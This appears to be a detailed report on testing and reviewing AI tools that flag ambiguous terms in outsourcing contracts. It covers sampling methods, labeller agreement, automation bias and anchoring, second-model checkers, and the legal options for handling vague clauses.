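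1. **Choose contracts by type.** Take 30 recent outsourcing agreements, for example, and draw ten sentences at random from each. Sentences in one contract often share wording, so 300 sentences from three contracts would be much weaker evidence. Each further type needs its own sample.
2. **Set the rules.** Write down what counts as ambiguous and how many misses the firm will accept.
3. **Label the sentences before anyone sees the flags.** The labellers should have the whole contract and its related documents.
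4. **Run the tool as the firm would use it.** Use the same prompts, settings and documents as on a real project, then count the false alarms and misses among the labelled sentences.
5. **Check more unflagged sentences.** Draw another 150 at random from those the tool passed, and mix in some flagged ones so that the labellers can't tell which are which.

Labelling takes most of the time. ConRAP's four labellers spent ten working days, at about four hours a day, on 1,000 sentences. Two people labelled each sentence. If all four worked those hours, each label took four or five minutes. At that pace, two people who both label the same 300 sentences would need about 45 hours in total.

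If 10% of the sentences are ambiguous, the sample of 300 will contain about 30 ambiguous sentences and 270 clear ones. The clear sentences are enough to measure false alarms fairly well. If the tool flags 60% of them, the true rate is probably within six percentage points of that. Recall is much less certain because it is measured on only about 30 sentences. If the tool misses one of them, it might be missing as many as 15% of the ambiguities in such contracts.

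The second sample is there because of this uncertainty. Suppose the labellers find no ambiguity in a random sample of 150 unflagged sentences. If 2% of all unflagged sentences were ambiguous, a sample of that size would contain none only about 5% of the time. The firm can therefore be about 95% confident that the true share is below 2%, but it can't conclude that the share is zero. The limit rises to about 3% if the labellers find one ambiguous sentence, and to about 4% if they find two.

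When a sample contains no misses, dividing 3 by its size gives nearly the same limit. A team that considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms needs fewer than 1% of unflagged sentences to be misses, so it would have to check about 300 of them and find no misses. These limits assume the sentences are independent, which is another reason to take only a few from each contract.

Reynolds describes a similar trial, with invented results, at a law firm that wants an AI tool to draft research memos. The firm will accept defects in up to 3% of the memos that its lawyers have reviewed. For one type of question, it finds one defective memo in 200, so the true rate could be as high as 2.35%, and the tool passes. For another type, it finds 18 in 200, and the tool fails. Combining the two would give a rate of nearly 5%, which describes neither type and would lead the firm to reject the tool even for the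 type of question on which it had passed.

In a variation where the search results include irrelevant cases, two defects in 200 put the upper limit on the defect rate at 3.11%. Reynolds counts this as unresolved, so the firm would need to test more cases before deciding.

A small firm may not have the staff for all this. Reynolds suggests that it instead check the tool against a modest number of closed files, run it alongside normal work without relying on it, and record what goes wrong. For contracts, finished projects are especially useful because their change requests and customer queries show which terms caused trouble. The firm can run the tool on the original contract and see whether it flags those terms. This test won't find ambiguities that nobody noticed, and it supports a more limited use of the tool, such as an extra check after a full human review.

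The firm should keep the labelled sentences for later tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of cases whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or the document collection changes. The labels remain valid, so repeating the test takes far less work than the first trial. If the supplier won't freeze a version or announce its updates, the firm can rerun the set before each major contract. If the firm has used the old sentences to adjust its prompts, it should use new ones for the final test.

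Comparing overall scores isn't enough, because gains on some sentences can hide losses on others. In an example from Reynolds, testers added irrelevant text to questions. The average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average. After an update, the firm should list the ambiguous sentences that the old version flagged and the new one doesn't. Running the old version twice before the update shows how many flags change by chance.

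Past contracts can't cover every risk, since a counterparty could word a new one to mislead the tool.

### How an error reaches the finished work

Suppose a tool doesn't flag the missing deadline in the clause about changes to the service level agreement. An analyst assumes 30 days and writes that into the requirements. A developer builds a timer that sends the notice on day 30. The test passes because the tester checks the software against the requirements, and nobody goes back to the contract. The team learns of the error when the customer complains that it expected the notice before the change.

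A false alarm can also create a real ambiguity. If an analyst asks the customer about a term that the contract already settles, the customer may answer from memory and give a different figure. The requirement based on that answer then conflicts with the contract.

Singhal and colleagues warn of this kind of "ripple effect" but didn't measure it. Some evidence of its size comes from software. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks built from real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The initial request left out important requirements. An AI coding agent could question a simulated client before it started building the software, but not while building it.

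Two of the models tried the tasks under three conditions. Each figure is the share of tasks in which the finished software passed every test.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered between half and two-thirds of the loss caused by the missing information. The simulated customer had the complete requirements, so a real customer might be slower to answer or less sure of the answers.

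Li and colleagues also asked nine models to explain each requirement and compared the explanations with the code. When a model explained a requirement correctly, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 34% to 68% when the explanation was wrong. Part of the gap may arise because some requirements are harder both to explain and to build. Errors from misread requirements could be harder to notice in a real project. The researchers wrote their tests from the complete requirements, but a team that had misread the contract would probably write the same mistake into its tests.

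Coding agents may also remove a chance to catch the error. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that models now turn requirements directly into code. A human developer who doubted the 30-day figure might have asked where it came from, but an agent may implement it without asking.

A requirement can still be wrong after a good question and a full answer. In Li and colleagues' test, models gave wrong explanations for 3% to 6% of the initially missing requirements that the client had fully explained. A team can guard against this by asking the person who answered the question whether the finished requirement matches what they meant.

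## Checking the flags by hand: bias and over-reliance

Every score for ConRAP depends on the judgement of four people, who labelled the 1,000 test sentences as ambiguous or clear and later scored ConRAP's answers and clarification questions. Singhal and colleagues mention no lawyer among them. All four worked for a large IT company and had more than five years' experience implementing project requirements that came from contracts.

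A reviewer on a live project makes much the same judgements, but usually sees the tool's flags first. In experiments, seeing a machine's suggestion first has changed what law students, doctors and paid annotators decide, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

### How far the labellers agreed

Two of the four labelled each sentence independently. They agreed on 88% of the sentences, and a third person chose the final label for the other 120. Singhal and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, since two people would agree on many labels even without reading the sentences.

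kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance can be large. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students checked 188 debt cases against a list of legal requirements. They agreed 97% of the time on whether the papers proved who owned the debt, but kappa was only 0.65. On the debtor's address, they agreed 95% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.77. Nearly every case passed the ownership check, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement.

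ConRAP's labels were close to balanced, with 52.4% of them "ambiguous". If both labellers used the two labels in that proportion, they would agree by chance 0.524² + 0.476² of the time, or about 50%. Correcting the observed agreement of 88% for chance gives (0.88 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or about 0.76.

That fits poorly with the published kappa of 0.61. For 88% agreement to produce that kappa, each labeller would have had to put about 81% of the sentences in the same category. If the labels were balanced, a kappa of 0.61 would mean about 195 disputed sentences, not 120. Singhal and colleagues call 0.61 an average, so it may come from several pairs of labellers, some with small or unbalanced batches, but they don't give the calculation.

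Either figure counts as "substantial" agreement on the usual scale. The disputes still matter for ConRAP's most important number, the misses, because there were only 16. If the disputes were spread evenly, two experienced people had disagreed on about 25 of the 206 sentences ConRAP left unflagged, which is more than the number of misses. If the third labeller had decided eight of those 25 differently, there could have been as few as 8 misses or as many as 24. The same change in eight flagged sentences would move precision by only one percentage point. So ConRAP's precision is fairly secure, but its miss rate is much less so.

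### What the four judges could tell

The labellers' experience makes them good judges of whether an engineer could work from a sentence, but it doesn't qualify them to say what a clause does in law. A group like this might well have labelled the DBS clause about non-conformance reports as clear, and none of the scores would have shown the problem.

Using the same people for both jobs makes such a gap harder to detect. If all four tended to overlook payment conditions, they would label those sentences clear and would also miss ConRAP's failure to ask about them. This is evaluator bias, a systematic error in the judgements of the people who label or score the output. A third labeller from the same group can settle disputes but can't correct an error the whole group shares. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is open to this bias.

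The comparison between models is more trustworthy because the raters didn't know which model or method had produced each question, so they couldn't favour ChatGPT for its reputation. They could probably still recognise the weakest model, Dolly-V2, because a fifth of its questions failed the grammar check. The raters found 70% of ConRAP's questions useful, but they weren't given any human-written questions to rate, so we don't know whether an analyst would do better or worse.

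The ratings of the questions deserve less trust than the labels. Two people scored each question and the researchers averaged the results, but they don't report how closely the raters agreed. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. In that study, legal experts scored answers to 150 questions about contracts. Two experts gave the same score for correctness 77% of the time, but for relevance only 53%. Most of the questions that ConRAP's raters rejected failed on relevance, so another pair of raters could easily have arrived at a figure other than 70%.

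### Anchoring on the flag

ConRAP's labellers apparently worked from the contracts alone. A reviewer who sees the flag first may anchor on it, giving an answer closer to the flag than they would have reached on their own.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a language model's suggestions affected the choices of 410 paid annotators. The annotators read short extracts from community discussions about health and chose which of 20 themes applied, a task on which reasonable people differ. Some saw the model's suggestions, and others worked unaided. A majority of the unaided annotators chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81% to 87% for a majority of those who saw suggestions. The annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident.

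The effect on GPT-4's measured accuracy was just as large. Its F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's output was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the human labels. A firm that lets its labellers see the flags during a local trial will therefore overrate the tool. It may also put too much trust in agreement between reviewers, because two reviewers who saw the same flags will tend to agree.

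People anchor more on an AI system's answer when rejecting it takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants rejected fewer wrong figures when they also had to supply the right ones. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than age or other personal details did.

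In contract review, the software determines whether it is easier to accept a flag or dismiss it. If accepting a flag takes one click and dismissing it means searching three schedules for a definition, reviewers will accept some flags they should dismiss, and the customer will receive needless questions. If accepting a flag means drafting an email to the customer, reviewers may start to judge ambiguous wording clear enough.

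Both experiments used crowd workers, who have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that using crowd workers exaggerates the problem. Four of the studies it covers tested experts on tasks from their own work and found no automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Three others with a similar design found only weak evidence of this bias.

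Experts can also rely too much on AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

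A trial in real clinics found no such effect. According to *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report from those of doctors who hadn't. This suggests that the doctors didn't copy the reports wholesale. But if the chatbot was usually right, doctors who deferred to it would have written much the same notes anyway. The radiology experiment, by contrast, measured what happens when the system is wrong.

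Expertise probably reduces anchoring in a team checking contracts, but doesn't remove it. Anchoring should also be stronger when the team is checking for ambiguity, because the reviewer often can't look up the right answer.

### Law students with and without an assistant

The experiment closest to contract review is the court study by Worledge and colleagues. When someone sues over a debt and the defendant doesn't respond, a US court can grant a default judgment, but its staff should first check that the papers meet the legal requirements. Attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 judgments the court had granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough to have prevented the judgment altogether.

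Researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that labels each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and shows the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

The students without the assistant were right on about 88% of the requirements, and those with it were right on about 94%. The assistant also cut the average time per requirement by 26%. The table shows four of the seven requirements.

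| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim made in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Sum requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some of its wrong verdicts where unaided students had judged correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from accepting its correct verdicts. On the last requirement in the table, the assistant alone would have done slightly better than the students did with its help.

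Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students who reported a defect in the last-payment evidence were right 41% of the time without the assistant and 57% of the time with it. There is less evidence on missed defects because there were few to find. The assisted group found 17 of 18 mismatches between the request and the complaint, compared with 11 for the unaided group. But the assisted group found 12 of 19 address defects, one fewer than the unaided group, and each group found only three of the six problems with ownership of the debt.

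The setting also slightly favoured the assistant. When time ran out, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which may have hidden defects that the slower, unaided students would have found. Also, no student used the assistant long enough to become careless with it.

Flags on ambiguous wording probably won't bring the same gain. A student can check in seconds whether a quoted payment date is in the file, but deciding whether "appropriate" is clear enough for an engineer takes judgement. The design is still worth copying because the assistant gave a verdict with evidence on every requirement, including those it considered satisfied, whereas ConRAP gives no reason for leaving a sentence unflagged.

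### Silence is harder to check than a flag

Suppose a tool flags the missing deadline in the notification clause, with a note that a general notice clause supplies it. The reviewer can check the note against that clause. But if the tool doesn't flag that "in writing" might exclude email, nothing in its output refers to email, and the reviewer could check every flag and still miss the problem. To find it, the reviewer has to read the contract again, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

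New York's rules on AI in court filings require lawyers to review AI-assisted documents carefully. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) argues that reviewing the output can't meet this duty even in principle, because lawyers can catch an error of commission, such as an invented case, by looking it up, but not an error of omission, such as a binding decision that the tool never mentioned.

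Missed problems are somewhat easier to estimate in contracts than in court filings. A contract has a fixed number of sentences, so the team can check random samples, as in a local trial, to estimate how many ambiguities remain. But this gives only a rate, and the team will find only the ambiguities in the sample. No sample will include terms that are missing from the contract.

People also pay less attention where a machine has flagged nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, users have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag. Those systems were older and did not use language models, and there seems to be no equivalent measurement for contracts. A contract analyst who would have stopped at "in writing" when reading without the tool might move on because the sentence isn't highlighted.

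One of ConRAP's own scores has this weakness. Raters judged that ConRAP's questions, which averaged two or three per sentence, fully covered what needed clarifying in 83% of sentences. But the raters had just read those questions and had no list of their own to compare them with, so they could mark a question as missing only if they thought of it themselves. The true coverage is probably lower. Asking the raters to write their own questions first would have been a fairer test.

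### False alarms and invented objections

A reviewer can also trust a tool too little. Automation researchers call this disuse, and false alarms are a common cause. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five were wrong. They then bid for the right to use the tool on further tasks, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

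That is a modest decline for a fivefold increase in errors, but the participants had seen only ten results. On the test set, 286 of ConRAP's 794 flags were false alarms. On a contract where only one sentence in ten is ambiguous, about 85% of the flags could be wrong. After dismissing many false alarms in a row, a tired analyst may well dismiss a correct flag too.

Some false alarms are also hard to recognise because they sound sensible. Yule Guttenbeil, a lawyer who tests documents by asking AI models to attack them, writes in an opinion piece, *Hallucinated scepticism* (2026), that almost every time the model invents weak points instead of finding real ones. Guttenbeil sees this as a hazard for readers who aren't experts. This is one person's experience, but it fits ConRAP's results. When Singhal and colleagues told the model to list what was vague or missing, it found something in about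 951 sentences out of 1,000.

A confident tone doesn't help a reviewer tell real objections from invented ones. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three AI systems 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10 on each. On 19 problems, Meta AI was wrong but rated its confidence at 9 or higher. Perplexity did the same on nine problems and GPT-5.2 on four. The prompt told the models to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have encouraged overconfidence. Many contract tools also prompt their models to take an assertive role.

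A better test is to ask the reviewer to describe two readings of the term that would lead the team to do different work. This is easy for "any changes to the Service Level Agreement", because a team that must report every corrected typing error needs a different process from one that reports only new service levels. It is hard for "other employee benefits of any kind" in a clause that rules out all such claims, because few second readings, if any, would change the team's work.

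### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is for the reviewer to read the contract, mark every doubtful term and save the list before opening the tool's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI in software security, cites earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Nobody appears to have tested this with contracts, but it is the only remedy here that addresses both anchoring on the flags and assuming that unflagged terms are clear. Comparing the reviewer's list with the flags shows which terms each missed.

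A full reading takes extra time. A team without that time could reserve it for the clauses where a missed ambiguity would do the most harm, such as payment, acceptance and deadlines, and accept a weaker check elsewhere.

**Two reviewers should check the contract independently.** ConRAP's labellers disagreed on one sentence in eight, so a single reviewer's verdict is less certain than it looks. If two people each notice 85% of ambiguities and their oversights are unrelated, together they will notice about 98%. The true figure would be lower because some ambiguities are hard for everyone to notice. Pairing an analyst with a lawyer should help more than pairing two analysts, since they are less likely to miss the same things. Both have to finish before either sees the model's flags or the other's list, or the second review adds little.

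A coordinator can test whether a reviewer notices planted errors by removing some flags known to be right and adding some known to be wrong. Reviewers should know that the team does this, and the coordinator must restore the true flags before anyone acts on the list. The evidence for this is indirect. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had repeatedly encountered invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. Being caught out by invented citations may make people careful, but careful people may also find more of them.

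Planted errors act as a deterrent and also give the team a rough measurement. If a reviewer notices six of ten removed flags, their true detection rate could be between about 26% and 88%, so the team needs to pool results from several contracts before drawing conclusions about anyone. Too many planted errors would also add to the false alarms that already wear reviewers down.

A third person can settle disputes between reviewers, as happened with the 120 disputed sentences in the study by Singhal and colleagues. Worledge and colleagues instead collected three independent labels for every case and took the majority. This takes more work, but the third person doesn't know which cases are contentious. Either method produces a usable label for testing a tool. In live work, however, a vote can hide the ambiguity the team is looking for. If an analyst and an engineer have each read a clause carefully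 and understood it differently, the clause is probably ambiguous for that project, whichever reading a third colleague prefers.

For each flag, the reviewer logs why they accepted or rejected it and which clause settles the question. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's rules on human oversight, points out that a single decision will rarely prove that someone deferred to a machine, because establishing a bias usually takes many data points. The log supplies those data points and lets a team calculate the two rates that Williams uses to define appropriate reliance, namely how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. If 64% of a tool's flags are correct but a reviewer accepts 99% of all its flags, the reviewer isn't checking them.

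The form should require as much effort to accept a flag as to dismiss it. If only dismissals need a written reason, results from Beck and colleagues suggest that people will dismiss fewer flags to avoid writing one.

Explanations from the model don't reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that an explanation can sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation, and that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. A quotation with a link to the page is more useful than a paragraph of reasoning because it is quicker to check. Worledge and colleagues built their assistant around quotations for this reason.

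### A second model as the checker

Human review is slow, so some teams use a second language model to check the first one's output. How well this works depends heavily on what the second model has to judge.

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three language models on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public procurement. Each model had to write a judgment on a set of facts. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the results. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

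| Judgment written by | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o roughly agreed with the committee about the language of the better judgments but disagreed almost completely about the law. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave all three judgments zero out of 30, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28. GPT-4o also barely distinguished the worst judgment from the best. Karp and colleagues add that the fluent writing misled the human examiners too, until they looked more closely. Three exam scripts are a very small sample and GPT-4o is now old, so the marks are weak evidence about current models. They are still a good reason not to ask a model for one overall score on a set of flags.

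In LeMAJ, a model splits an answer about a contract into small factual points, marks each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any that are missing, instead of giving a single overall verdict. The researchers work for Amazon Web Services and Robin AI, which develops AI tools for contracts. On a public dataset, the method's correctness scores had a correlation of 0.70 with lawyers' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. Other automatic methods reached 0.20 at most. On Robin AI's own contracts, the correlation for correctness was only 0.26. For relevance, it was about 0.36 on both datasets.

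Enguehard and colleagues also report that LeMAJ's correctness scores matched the lawyers' in 95% of cases on the company's contracts. But typically more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so a checker that approved everything would have done nearly as well. The researchers estimate that letting people skip the answers LeMAJ rates highly would save up to half of the reviewing time. If people took the same shortcut with contract flags, they would again be treating the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, this time from a second model.

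Splitting the answers into individual points did help the human reviewers agree on correctness. When two experts marked each point instead of giving one score, their agreement rose from 77% to 88%. Their agreement on relevance hardly changed, at 54%, so experts can still disagree about whether a question is worth asking.

A second model is therefore most useful for narrow questions with evidence attached, such as whether a quoted clause sets the deadline given in the first model's output. It is much less reliable at detecting what is missing. Fox and colleagues found that even their better methods missed most omissions in medical notes.

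A second model that checks the flags may also defer to the first, as a person would. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether a model that audits software relies too much on another tool's assurances, and tries remedies borrowed from research on people. For contracts, the simplest precaution is to give the second model the contract without the first model's flags and then compare the two lists. It is safer to let the second model add flags than remove them, because a person can dismiss an extra flag but will never see one that was removed.

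## Deciding what to do about a flag

Once a reviewer confirms that a term is unclear, someone has to decide what to do about it, and clarifying it isn't always best. If a notification clause gives no deadline, for example, the provider could ask the customer for one, propose an amendment, or leave the clause alone so that it can choose its own timing. An analyst can safely make some of these choices alone, but others could change what the company owes.

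| Choice | When it fits | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Answer it from the contract | Another clause, a schedule or a related agreement settles the point | The analyst, with a lawyer if two clauses compete |
| Ask your own side (a law firm's client, or the manager who negotiated the deal) | Somebody may remember what the parties meant | The analyst |
| Ask the other side | The team can't build without the answer | The contract manager, after a lawyer has read the question |
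| Redraft | Nobody has signed yet, or the point is worth an amendment | A lawyer for the wording, the deal's business owner for the substance |
| Rely on a legal default | The law supplies a term that the company can live with | A lawyer |
| Leave it | The vagueness does no harm, or it helps | A lawyer and the delivery lead together |

Searching the contract and asking colleagues should come first, because both take little effort and neither involves the other side. If the account manager says "we agreed 30 days", that is a good reason to expect the customer to confirm it, but it is only one side's version, and the customer may remember it differently.

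Redrafting is easy before signature and much harder afterwards, when both parties have to agree. An informal answer may be enough to work from but not be binding. In *Rock Advertising v MWB Business Exchange Centres* (2018), the UK Supreme Court enforced a clause that allowed changes only in signed writing, so a new payment plan that the parties had allegedly agreed orally had no effect. A deadline that an analyst settles by phone could have no legal effect for the same reason.

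A model can draft the new clause, but somebody who knows the deal has to check it. Mik (2026) warns in *Contractual Deepfakes* that contracts written by language models may be enforceable but unsuitable for the transaction. For a delivery team, such a clause is worse than an obvious error because it would bind the company to terms that don't suit the deal.

### Wording the parties left open on purpose

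Sometimes a flag is correct, but the parties chose the vague wording deliberately. For example, a vendor may be unable to guarantee that it will restore a failed service within four hours for every fault, while the customer won't accept 24. Both can agree to "reasonable efforts". Asking them for a number of hours would restart the argument that the phrase was meant to avoid.

Such wording can still have expensive consequences. In 2005, Blackpool Airport promised the airline Jet2 to use its "best endeavours" to promote the airline's low-cost services. The contract didn't mention opening hours, and five years later the airport refused to handle Jet2's flights outside its normal hours. In *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012), the Court of Appeal held by two to one that the promise was certain enough to enforce and that the airport had broken it, even though staying open late lost the airport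 money. An operations manager who had checked the contract only for stated hours would have missed the obligation to handle those flights.

The best-studied example of a vague term that the parties could easily have made precise is the "material adverse change" clause in contracts to buy companies. Months can pass between signing and completion, so the contract usually lets the buyer withdraw if the business suffers such a change. Few of these clauses give a figure, such as "a fall in revenue of more than 20%".

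The usual explanation is that a precise term takes time and money to negotiate, while a vague one adds expense only if a dispute arises. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, defend vague terms as a way for parties to move spending from drafting to enforcement. Cost doesn't fully explain the missing figure, because a revenue threshold costs little to write or prove.

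Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, offer another reason to leave a term vague. Revenue is a poor measure of what the buyer cares about, since it can dip in a healthy business or hold up for a while in a failing one. The seller usually knows whether the business is healthy, but the buyer and the court don't. If the term is vague and the buyer withdraws, the seller has to decide whether to pay for a lawsuit, and that decision reveals something about the business.

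Suppose a seller would gain $100 million by winning, and the lawsuit would cost it $10 million either way. If the business is sound, the seller has an 80% chance of winning, so suing is worth $70 million on average. If the business has deteriorated, the chance is only 5%, and suing loses $5 million on average. Only the seller of a sound business sues, so a buyer without a good reason to withdraw can expect to be sued. If the lawsuit cost $2 million, both kinds of seller would sue, and if it cost $90 million, neither would. Choi and Triantis therefore argue that vagueness helps only when legal costs fall within a certain range relative to the amount at stake. They don't compare vagueness with other ways of solving the same problem.

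A Delaware court applied one of these clauses in *Akorn v. Fresenius Kabi* (2018). Fresenius had agreed to buy Akorn, a US drug maker, for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's earnings then collapsed, and serious problems emerged in the data behind its regulatory filings. The judge estimated that those problems would cost about $900 million, or 21% of Akorn's value. The judge found that material in the circumstances, but did not make 21% a general threshold, and allowed Fresenius to withdraw. No Delaware court had released a buyer on this ground before, so for years nobody could have told an analyst how serious a problem had to be before a buyer could withdraw.

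Choi and Triantis point out that the analysis carries over to "best efforts", but a team that has to restore a service still needs a number. The vendor might set an internal target of four hours and design the support rota around it, while the contract continues to require reasonable efforts. The specification should label this as the vendor's own target, because if it says "the contract requires restoration within four hours", the customer or a judge could later believe that it does. A lawyer should confirm that the target is demanding enough to satisfy the vague term.

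Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, gives drafters six questions. Vague wording is the better choice if it brings a material strategic advantage, or if a precise term would disclose confidential information, send a bad signal, introduce errors, or give the other party a rule to circumvent. In the last two cases, the drafter may also want to add precise examples. The remaining questions concern the cost of being precise, how central the provision is to the work, and how likely a dispute is. A provision central to the parties' intended performance should normally be precise, and this includes many of the terms a delivery team worries about.

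The text alone seldom shows whether vagueness is deliberate. Arbel and Hoffman list three common reasons for a contract's silence on a point: the parties disagreed and chose not to settle it, they agreed but didn't think it worth writing down, or nobody thought of it. The negotiators may know which reason applies, and earlier drafts also help. If "within 10 days" in a draft became "promptly" in the signed version, a lawyer should find out why before anyone asks the customer to put the number back.

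### When the law supplies the missing term

A contract can be valid without a stated price. Under section 2-305 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the statute that governs sales of goods in almost every US state, if a buyer and seller meant to be bound but left the price open, the price is whatever is reasonable at the time of delivery. If they meant to be bound only once they had agreed a price, and never did, there is no contract. Another section requires delivery within a reasonable time if the contract doesn't set one. English statutes have similar rules for goods. They also require a supplier of services to do the work within a reasonable time if the contract sets no deadline, and let the supplier charge a reasonable amount if it sets no price.

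The type of contract affects which default applies. An outsourcing agreement is mostly for services, so the US rules on goods may not cover it. American courts can then follow the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of US case law, under which a court may supply an essential missing term that is "reasonable in the circumstances". English courts imply a term if the contract wouldn't work without it, or if both parties would have answered "Oh, of course!" to anyone who suggested it.

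Courts don't fill every gap in a contract. In *Oglebay Norton v. Armco*, a 1990 Ohio case that Arbel and Hoffman cite, the contract relied on a published price list that had ceased to exist, and the court filled the gap. But in *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), a New York court refused to enforce a promise of a "fair share" of the profits because it was too indefinite. A lawyer can say which outcome is more likely, so an analyst shouldn't have to guess.

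For requirements, the main weakness of legal defaults is that they tend to fill a gap with a vague word such as "reasonable". The company can learn from the default that it has a duty and roughly how a court would judge it, but the team still has to choose a time period, and should choose one comfortably inside what a court would accept.

### What asking can cost

Asking the other side a question can reopen the negotiation. The provider in the notification example can currently give notice when it suits its release schedule. If it asks "How many days' notice do you need?", the customer may say 60, and the provider will find it awkward to refuse after inviting the answer. The customer may also use the question to ask for other changes.

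Questions also reveal what worries the person asking. A vendor that asks for a precise definition of "major outage" may appear to expect an outage. Arbel and Hoffman quote the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, who observed that businesses sometimes avoid proposing a written term because doing so may make them seem quick to sue or inflexible. That risk is greatest before signing, when the other side can still choose another supplier.

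The question and its answer also leave a record. An email asking whether "support" includes weekends shows that the sender knew the word might cover them. The clarification questions that a tool generates may also matter in a dispute, even if nobody sends them. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts should be able to look into how a contract was drafted, including which models the parties used, what the models predicted about a gap, and whether anyone raised the gap and then dropped it. In *Prompts and Large Language Models*, Wang (2024) finds it unclear under Australian law whether the prompts used to draft a contract count as part of the negotiations and whether a court could use them to interpret the contract.

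Lawyers' communications with their clients have some protection from disclosure, but a delivery team shouldn't assume that its exchanges with a chatbot do. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a criminal case in New York, a federal judge held that legal privilege didn't cover documents that the defendant had produced with Claude without instructions from a lawyer. A team that expects a dispute over a clause should therefore involve a lawyer before it runs the analysis. For ordinary flags, it is enough to write the log in neutral terms, such as "Notice period not stated; ask customer". An entry like "customer hasn't noticed, don't mention" would look bad in court.

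Silence can also be risky. Under the Restatement, if one party knows what the other understands by a term, and the other has no reason to know of a different meaning, the second party's meaning prevails. If a customer's emails clearly show that it expects notice before a change, the provider can't safely keep quiet and rely on the missing deadline. A flag may alert the provider to that difference.

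Asking the customer is usually much less risky than building the wrong thing. The coding agents that Li and colleagues tested did far better when they could question the client first. Careful wording can reduce the risk of an unfavorable answer. "We plan to send notices ten working days before each change. Does that suit your team?" proposes an answer the vendor can accept, whereas "What does the contract require?" leaves the answer to the customer's lawyers. But the customer may agree to the proposed ten days without much thought, so a team that needs to know what the customer does with the notices should ask that first.

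### When a bidder has to ask

Courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. In US government contracts, this would normally help the contractor, because the government writes the contract. But if the ambiguity is obvious ("patent", in the language of US courts), the contractor must ask about it before bidding. A contractor that doesn't ask and later insists on its own reading will usually lose, even if that reading is reasonable.

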